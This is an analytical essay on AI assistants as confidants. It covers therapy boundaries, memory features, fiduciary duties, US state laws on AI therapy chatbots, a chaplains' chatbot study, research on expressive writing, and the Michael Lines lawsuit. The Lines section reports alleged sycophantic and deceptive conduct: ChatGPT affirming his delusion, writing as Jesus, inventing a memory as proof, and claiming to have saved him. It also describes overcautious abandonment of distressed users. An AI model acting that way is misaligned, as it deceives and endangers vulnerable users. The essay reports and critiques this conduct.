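The psychoanalyst Robert Langs thought a therapist could violate the boundary of time by bringing up an earlier session. Gutheil and Gabbard reply that most clinicians would find this extreme, because therapy depends on continuity. Langs's worry makes more sense for an assistant with a memory feature. Suppose a woman tells it that her father beat her, and a month later asks it to help with a birthday card for him. She would expect her past to come up in therapy, but here she may only want a card, and mentioning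 the beatings could shock her. The assistant should usually leave the subject alone unless she raises it or seems to be in danger.

Therapists can decide whether something falls within their role by asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" The question is less useful for a general-purpose assistant, which people also use for recipes and job applications. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who wrote a stern letter to a patient's employer about her workload, and they consider the letter a possible boundary violation. An assistant that drafts such a letter at a user's request does nothing wrong, because the user decides whether to send it. If the assistant had access to her email and sent the letter because it thought she was overworked, it would be interfering in her life much as the therapist did.

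Self-disclosure raises a different problem for a model. One psychologist in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues said she might mention her own sleepless nights to a patient who couldn't sleep. A therapist has to consider whether such a story would help the patient. A model has no such experiences, so the same story from it would be false, and it should never invent one.

Phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" are less misleading, since most of Cao and colleagues' interviewees did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings. A sensible rule would forbid a model from claiming that it has a life or a body, or that it has been bereaved, but let it write that a user's week sounds exhausting. Companies should be stricter with products for children or for people who are losing touch with reality, because these users may take even conventional phrases literally.

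### Withdrawing a listener

A retiring therapist normally tells her patients in advance, discusses the ending with them and helps them find someone else, but a company can withdraw a chatbot overnight. Iftikhar and colleagues recall that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. People who relied on the helpline lost both.

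A company may also replace the model but keep the product's name and the user's saved memories. The assistant then has the same information about the user but responds differently, as if a new therapist had taken over the notes without introducing himself. For many people this will be a minor annoyance, but Kirk and colleagues found that people could be sad to part from a warm model after only a month, and some users will have confided in the same model for much longer.

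A company could reduce the distress by announcing the change some weeks ahead, keeping the old model available for a while, and letting users save their conversations. The announcement should come from the company. If the model wrote that it would miss the user, it would be claiming a feeling it may not have and making it harder for her to leave. The company may have to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, but it could still tell users the same day where else to find help.

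Abandonment can also happen within a conversation. In the example of the lonely client, one psychologist objected that someone who felt rejected had been rejected again.

### A fiduciary's loyalty and the missing licence

Many of these boundaries follow from a broader duty of loyalty. The law imposes this duty on fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, who must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes the same standard for conversational agents. Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs an agent to seem understanding and give personal advice.

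Under this standard, an assistant could not prolong conversations at the expense of a user's mental health. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, so if a payday lender had funded the company behind the assistant, the assistant would mention this when a user asked about loans. The company could not sell or use private information in ways that harmed the user, which is close to canon 984's rule for confessors.

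Even if a tool can't be loyal, Erickson says the duty of loyalty can fall on the company that makes it, which seems right. Reconciling this duty with the one directors already owe the company is harder. If a lonely subscriber would be better off cancelling, loyalty to her would cost the company money. Law firms face similar conflicts and have to put the client first, so the arrangement is possible, but legislators would need to specify which duty takes priority.

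Disclosing conflicts of interest would do little for people in distress, who are unlikely to read a data policy or weigh a notice about advertising revenue. Professional codes forbid therapists from having some conflicts of interest even if the patient agrees to them, and a fiduciary rule for AI assistants should also forbid some conflicts regardless of the user's consent. For instance, it could forbid a company from using what a user writes about suicide to choose advertisements.

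Enforcement is also difficult because no licensing board oversees chatbots or their makers. A lawsuit for disloyalty could compensate a user after the harm, but it would not check anyone's competence beforehand. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest certification for AI systems sold for mental health use, regular audits, penalties, and a trained professional to monitor users for distress.

A regulator that could withdraw a product's certificate would have something like the power to strike off a therapist. It might hesitate to use that power against a popular assistant, because millions of people would lose the assistant at once, including those it was helping. The regulator could more easily order the company to correct a particular failure by a fixed date and fine it for every day of delay.

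### Laws on AI therapy

Some American states have used their power over professional licences to restrict AI therapy. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

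The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to suggest that an AI system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human before the first use, after seven days without use, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell users' messages or use them to choose which products to advertise, but it may use them to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. A company could therefore offer a paid upgrade just after a user writes that she feels desperate, which a loyal adviser would not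 do.

Five more states passed restrictions on AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Further details are in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

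| State | In force (2026) | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 17 June | Companies may not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study |
| Rhode Island | 22 June | Nobody may offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Tennessee | 1 July | Nobody may present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional |
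| Maine | 29 July | Nobody may offer therapy unless a licensed professional delivers it |
| Colorado | 12 August | Therapists may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with clients unless they take part in real time |

California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

It is unclear how far these laws apply to general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT is probably outside Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for care. Nevada also forbids companies from knowingly programming a system to call itself a therapist, but Sophie Rottenberg herself entered the prompt that turned ChatGPT into "Harry". Illinois defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, which could cover much of what people ask of assistants, though OpenAI could answer that it doesn't offer ChatGPT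 as therapy.

The main argument against the bans is that they take help away from people who can't get a therapist. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada may deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. A ban also doesn't make human therapists cheaper or easier to find. Judy Amabile, a state senator who sponsored Colorado's law, replied that some AI products are "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care", according to the Colorado House Democrats. She is right that a low price doesn't make a treatment good, but the patient may otherwise get no treatment.

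Therapists also have an interest in the outcome. One stated aim of the Illinois act was to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The Nevada social workers' association wrote that it had "led the charge" for that state's law (NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*). Therapists' concern for patients may be sincere, but legislators should remember that therapists also compete with chatbots.

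The bans may push people towards products that nobody has tested as treatment. A company that builds a therapy chatbot and puts it through clinical trials may be unable to sell it in Illinois or Nevada, while residents can still confide in a general-purpose assistant. Vermont's law handles this better, because it exempts approved research and lets professionals prescribe or recommend digital treatments that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised, provided they review the services. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research.

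Illinois also lists "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" among its examples of therapeutic communication, although only in a clinical or professional setting. A cautious company might respond by having its assistant end the conversation whenever a user mentions distress, which would repeat the failure that the psychologist called abandonment. The legislature could prevent this by stating that a general-purpose assistant may comfort people as long as the company doesn't present it as a therapist.

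## Eighteen chaplains build chatbots: what a listener who remembers adds

Chaplains comfort people without claiming to be their therapists, and often see the same person for months. A chatbot can now write much of what a chaplain might say. But the chaplain will remember next week what the person told her, and that has value apart from a kind reply.

### Four chatbots in an hour

In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) asked 18 chaplains at universities in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build chatbots for students. The chaplains used an OpenAI tool that turns written instructions into a customised version of ChatGPT. Each made one chatbot for students in general and three for invented students. Maya had left the religion she grew up in and wanted to talk about belonging and purpose. Leo had lost a close relative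 and was falling behind in his classes. Samira was devout and wanted support from someone who understood her faith. The chaplains tested each chatbot by typing what such a student might write, and the researchers interviewed them before and after.

The researchers grouped the chaplains' comments under four themes: listening, connecting, carrying and wanting.

Chaplains listen by letting the student talk first, and they often say nothing for a while. They show that they have understood with a nod or a pained expression. The chatbots answered every message immediately and at length. One chaplain noticed that a chatbot answered a single line about losing one's mother with about 300 words.

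Connecting depends heavily on being in the same room. One chaplain wears a pride ribbon so that students know they are welcome. Another remembered how surprised students were during the pandemic that they could still see her in person.

The researchers used "wanting" to mean that the chatbots seemed to be after something. The chatbots kept asking for more information and offering more advice, while the chaplains try to have no agenda. One chaplain thought ChatGPT "wants to be liked", though she doubted that she could really use the word "wants".

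A company could fix some of this by making its chatbot give shorter replies and ask fewer questions, but it would be harder to give the chatbot what the chaplains called carrying.

### What chaplains mean by carrying

When the chaplains talk about carrying someone's worry, they mean taking it in, caring about it, and accepting responsibility for what they say in return. One chaplain thought that people usually find the solution within themselves but need somebody else's "help to carry that". Another imagined reading a student a chatbot's advice on finding meaning. He said the advice would be correct, but the student would be disappointed because they could have found it in a self-help book. It would mean more coming from someone who had struggled with the same question, he said, because then it would be "a meeting between two lives".

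Carrying combines several things that can exist separately. Suppose Leo tells a chaplain that he stopped visiting his grandfather in the last month because he couldn't bear to see him so ill. The chaplain will still know this when she next meets Leo. If she gives him bad advice, she will have to answer for it. She may have avoided a dying relative herself, and she may worry about Leo on her way home. A memory feature could let a model recall what Leo said, and a company could take responsibility for the model's advice. Neither would give the model the experience of having a dying relative, and whether a model can worry about anyone is an open question.

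Not all the chaplains saw a chatbot's memory as an advantage. One complained that ChatGPT remembers what people enter but has "no guaranteed or absolute code of silence". She seems to have thought, as the Catholic Church does, that a listener who remembers must also be able to keep a secret.

The study is good evidence of what chaplains believe they offer, but it can't show how much of it students need. No real students took part. The chaplains spent about five minutes on each chatbot and nobody returned to one a week later, so they couldn't see whether continuity would change their minds. Chaplains also have a professional interest in concluding that a chatbot can't do their work. The interviewers encouraged contrasts by asking how a chatbot conversation might "feel different from interacting with a real person", and several of the remarks about carrying came before the chaplains had built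 anything.

A larger panel was less one-sided. Winiger and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, surveyed experts in two rounds, and 83 completed both. The experts ranked the loss of human connection as the greatest risk. About 95% agreed that AI can already help with administrative tasks, but only 42% said the same about direct work with patients. Yet 46% judged that the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks, which suggests that the experts weren't only defending their jobs.

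### How much writing helps with no listener

Some of the relief of confiding may come simply from putting an experience into words. Psychologists have tested this by taking the listener away.

Pennebaker and Beall (1986) began this research. They had noticed that people who lost a spouse to suicide or an accident were more likely to fall ill in the following year if they had not confided in anyone. Those who confided less also brooded more about the death. This doesn't prove that silence harmed them, since people already doing badly may have found it harder to talk. So Pennebaker and Beall ran an experiment in which college students wrote about either a traumatic event in their lives or something trivial. The students who wrote about trauma later reported fewer doctor visits.

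Hundreds of studies of "expressive writing" followed. Participants typically write for 20 minutes on three consecutive days about their "very deepest thoughts and feelings", without worrying about grammar. Pennebaker's standard instructions promise confidentiality, so participants don't have to think about a reader.

*Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and adds a new one. The effect size *d* is the difference between the average results of the writing group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

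| Year | Who wrote | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Healthy people | 13 | 0.49 overall |
| 2004 | People with physical or mental health problems | 9 | 0.21 for physical health; no significant effect on psychological health |
| 2006 | A broad mix of people | 146 | 0.15 overall |
| 2013 | People with post-traumatic stress disorder, working with trained therapists | 9 | 0.81, on a very similar scale |
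| 2018 | Physically healthy adults without that disorder | 39 | No significant lasting effect on depressive symptoms |

The 1998 figure comes from Smyth's *Written emotional expression*. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 means a randomly chosen writer does better than a randomly chosen non-writer about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.15, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 2006 analysis included many dissertations, which are less likely than journal articles to report only striking results, so its lower estimate is probably nearer the truth.

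Researchers still disagree about whether writing helps with psychological symptoms. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* cites four meta-analyses that found benefits and two that found no psychological improvement. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a review of studies of health workers, found benefits most consistently for depression and trauma symptoms, and less so for anxiety.

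We can't tell from the table how much of the 0.81 comes from adding a therapist. Those writers all had post-traumatic stress disorder, so they had more room to improve, and the therapists did more than listen.

The main explanations of why writing helps don't require a listener either. People who write may no longer have to work at holding something back, or may find a memory less frightening after facing it repeatedly. Writing may also help them turn a confusing event into a coherent story. Pennebaker found that people who used more words such as "because" and "realize" benefited more.

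A chatbot without memory should therefore be able to offer at least what a blank page does. It might offer more, because Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects when people wrote about a specific topic, and a chatbot can ask Leo which visit he regrets missing. But it might offer less if it answers his first sentence with 300 words of advice and he stops writing.

### Telling a person and telling a machine

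Another person's presence can make it harder to talk. Pennebaker, Hughes and O'Heeron (1987), in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, had students talk aloud about a traumatic event, half of them alone with a tape recorder and half to a silent "confessor" behind a curtain. The confessor's presence inhibited the students. The experiment resembled a confessional with a priest who never answers, so it can't show whether a good answer would make up for that inhibition.

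A reply can help even when it comes from a stranger. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people wrote for 15 minutes about something stressful in their lives. Some then received a reply that they believed came from another participant, someone they had never met and had no reason to expect to meet again. A reply that helped them see the event differently reduced their distress, but one that offered only emotional support helped no more than getting no reply.

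Early experiments suggested that people find it easier to confide in a machine. Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who believed an animated interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than people who thought a human was controlling it. In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner found that people gained as much from an emotional conversation when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. A human wrote the replies in both cases, so the study tested the effect of people's beliefs about the listener and offers little evidence of how well a real chatbot would have answered.

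Rubin and colleagues showed people AI-written replies and reported in 2025 that people found the same reply more empathic and supportive if they believed it came from a human. Some preferred waiting for a person's reply to getting a chatbot's immediately. But Wester and colleagues cite other research in which people rated AI as more compassionate than humans. Both findings may be right, since people can admire a reply's wording and still value it less once they know that nobody meant it.

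These studies also measured different things. A person may find it easier to tell a chatbot about a theft, feel just as relieved that evening, and still think a human's reply would have been worth more. One likely reason is that a person who replies has chosen to spend time on them, while a chatbot answers everyone. But the interviews by Cao and colleagues showed that people can confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares.

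The experiments on disclosure to machines used short encounters, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the listener still knows the secret a month later.

### Familiarity, follow-up and promises

Suppose the man who stole from his brother tells a university chaplain about it in March and promises to pay the money back by the end of April. Her memory of the conversation could help him in several ways, and the evidence differs for each.

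**She knows his story.** He doesn't have to explain the theft again, and she will understand why an invitation to his brother's birthday worries him. An assistant needs some kind of memory to do the same, but it can make him feel understood without one. Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that kept no record of earlier sessions. So a user's sense that an assistant knows him is poor evidence that it does.

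**She can follow up.** The best evidence that following up on a disclosure matters is the study cited by Gould and colleagues, in which most callers credited a crisis line's follow-up calls with keeping them alive. But the callers may have benefited more from the renewed contact than from being remembered. A worker who had only read the notes could ask most of the same questions, and so could an assistant with a memory feature and permission to message the user first.

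**She can hold him to his promise.** The evidence is thinnest for this benefit. Pirkis and colleagues suspected that a lack of such accountability kept frequent callers ringing, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately. An assistant could ask the man at the end of April whether he has paid, though a calendar could also remind him. The chaplain's question has more force only if he cares what she thinks of him and would hate to tell her that he has spent the money. That might also make him avoid her, and then she couldn't help him at all.

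Someone who makes a promise to an AI assistant can delete its memory and start again with an assistant that has no record of the promise. This is a relief if he made a foolish promise late at night, but it is less useful if he knows that he breaks promises as soon as nobody is watching.

Telling the chaplain is risky because he can't make her forget. Fear of this may stop him from telling her at all, and an anonymous volunteer spares him the risk. But the risk may also be part of what makes telling her worthwhile. If she greets him as warmly the next week, he learns that someone can know about the theft and still think well of him. He can't learn that from a diary, and a volunteer he will never meet again can show him that only during the call.

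The experiments described here did not test this last benefit. Researchers could do so by assigning people to confide either in a counsellor they will meet again or in one they won't, then comparing how ashamed the two groups feel a month later. If there were no difference, much of what chaplains believe about carrying would look doubtful.

An assistant may give the man the worst of both arrangements. He takes a lasting risk, because the company may keep a copy of what he wrote even after he deletes it, but he doesn't gain a listener who knows what he confessed and still thinks well of him.

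### What a memory feature keeps

OpenAI described the memory feature it introduced in 2024 as saving details that "might be useful for future conversations". That test works well for details such as a user being vegetarian or having two children, but it is an odd one for a confession. The feature might save that the man has a brother and leave out the theft. It might also save the theft and leave out his remorse, in which case the model would later treat him as a thief who had never regretted it.

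The chaplain's memory is also selective and can be wrong. But she was there, so she can often remember the context of a detail, for example that he was crying when he admitted it. A model that receives one saved sentence has no context to check it against unless the product also lets it search the old chat.

Reusing a disclosure can serve the company as well as the user. Wester and colleagues mention references to past conversations among the techniques designers have used to make people feel closer to a chatbot. Asking "How did it go with your brother?" may help a user keep a promise, and may also bring him back to the product. He can't tell from the question which purpose the designers had in mind.

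Etienne Brisson, who founded a support group for people who have had delusions involving AI, considers memory especially damaging. In Futurism's *Crazy Train*, he describes how people feel "seen, heard, validated" when ChatGPT remembers everything about them, even if their views are fantastical. His impression comes from people who were harmed, so he wouldn't hear from people memory helped. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats made little difference, but its averages could hide serious harm to a few people. For now, the claim that memory can reinforce a delusion rests on individual cases.

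### Michael Lines and the delusion that lasted for weeks

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he started using ChatGPT in August 2023 for things like meal plans, powerlifting and the stock market. In 2024 doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder, and that autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which diverted after he clashed with the airline's staff.

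On 1 March, Lines wrote to ChatGPT that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really believe it, and that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". By his account, ChatGPT answered that he might have a divine calling and that doubt was "part of the journey". Over the following weeks it began to write to him as Jesus. At the end of March he took an overdose while ChatGPT was still replying. An emergency team found him unconscious several hours later, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital.

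No court has tested this account. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that ChatGPT did advise the man to seek professional help in some chats. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaint, according to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*. Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its models encourage users to seek real-world help.

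The lawyers claim that OpenAI's memory feature, which was on by default, collected Lines's medical history, relationships and beliefs into a "psychiatric profile" that kept him talking. They also argue that OpenAI should have noticed he was getting worse, since it stored all his chats. The two claims are compatible, because someone who knows about a person's illness can use that knowledge to flatter him or to get him to a doctor.

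In two of the exchanges, an appeal to memory might have strengthened the delusion. When Lines wrote on 22 March that he was seeing "GPT manipulation", ChatGPT allegedly tried to prove it was real by claiming that it had once seen him carve a word into something. After the overdose, it brought up earlier conversations about his dead mother and wrote that it had saved him because he mattered to her. A chaplain who knew about his mother might also have mentioned her, as a reason to stay alive, but would not have claimed to have rescued him.

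It is uncertain how much of this depended on the memory feature. At the time of the overdose, ChatGPT could still carry only a list of saved items from one chat to the next. The delusion could also have continued because Lines stayed in one long chat, where the model's input included his earlier messages, or because he explained his beliefs again in each new chat. OpenAI should be able to tell from its logs which of these happened.

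Agreeableness is a rival explanation. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that agreeableness is the main design feature behind the delusions AI encourages, because "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like". OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o, the model Lines used, for being too agreeable. Brinsa points out that this was in late April, so that update can't explain what ChatGPT wrote in March. Earlier versions may still have been agreeable enough to explain it.

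ChatGPT's agreeableness seems a more basic fault than its memory. If it had been willing to disagree, the saved diagnosis would have been a reason for concern when Lines announced that he was Jesus. But memory could still have prolonged the agreement. A new chat with no record of the delusion would have given the model another chance to respond sensibly, and it might sometimes have done so. If OpenAI still has the model, it could test this by rerunning his March messages with and without the saved items and counting how often the replies affirm his belief.

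Switching memory off would also have made the change in Lines harder to notice. He had not been religious, and for more than a year he had asked ChatGPT about ordinary things. A chaplain who had known him that long would have noticed the change, while a stranger might have taken him for a devout man with unusual ideas. The information about self-harm that OpenAI now carries between chats might have helped identify Lines as at risk in the last days of March, but probably not at the beginning of the month, when he was still asking whether he was deluded.

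### Whether retrieved text counts as remembering

When an assistant looks up a saved sentence and asks the man about his brother, we can reasonably say that it remembers. Therapists reread their notes before a session, and patients don't complain that this isn't really memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger argument in 1998, using the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it when other people would rely on memory. They argued that if the notebook does the same job as memory, its contents are part of his mind, just as other people's memories are part of theirs. On this view, it doesn't matter that the first conversation left the model itself unchanged, as long as the right information turns up at the right time and affects the reply.

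The other answer is that remembering a conversation means having been part of it. A chaplain who takes over a colleague's files can read about the theft, but the man would find it strange if she said, "I remember how hard it was for you to tell me." A model that reads a saved note is in her position, even when the product has the same name as before. It also has no record of the conversation apart from the note. If the man edits the note to say he "borrowed" the money, the chaplain who heard his confession would object, but the model will probably treat the theft as a loan in its next reply.

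A defender of the first answer can rightly reply that someone could tamper with the notebook too, and that human memories also change without their owners noticing. But the man in the example wants a listener he can't edit, because it's hard to hold him to a record he can rewrite whenever he likes.

Which answer is better depends on why he wants the chatbot to remember. Retrieved text is enough if he wants a reminder or wants to avoid telling the whole story again. But if he wants somebody to know what he did and think well of him anyway, even a better memory feature wouldn't be enough, because saving his words doesn't involve forming an opinion of him. That would take a model that can think well or badly of people, and nobody knows whether one exists.

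The assistant can at least be accurate about where its information comes from. "A note saved from an earlier chat mentions money you owe your brother" is clumsier than "I remember what you told me", but it lets the user correct the note and doesn't imply that anyone was present in the earlier chat. The difference is small for most users but matters more to someone like Lines, who had correctly guessed that he was talking to a program. By his account, it responded with an invented memory as proof that he was wrong.
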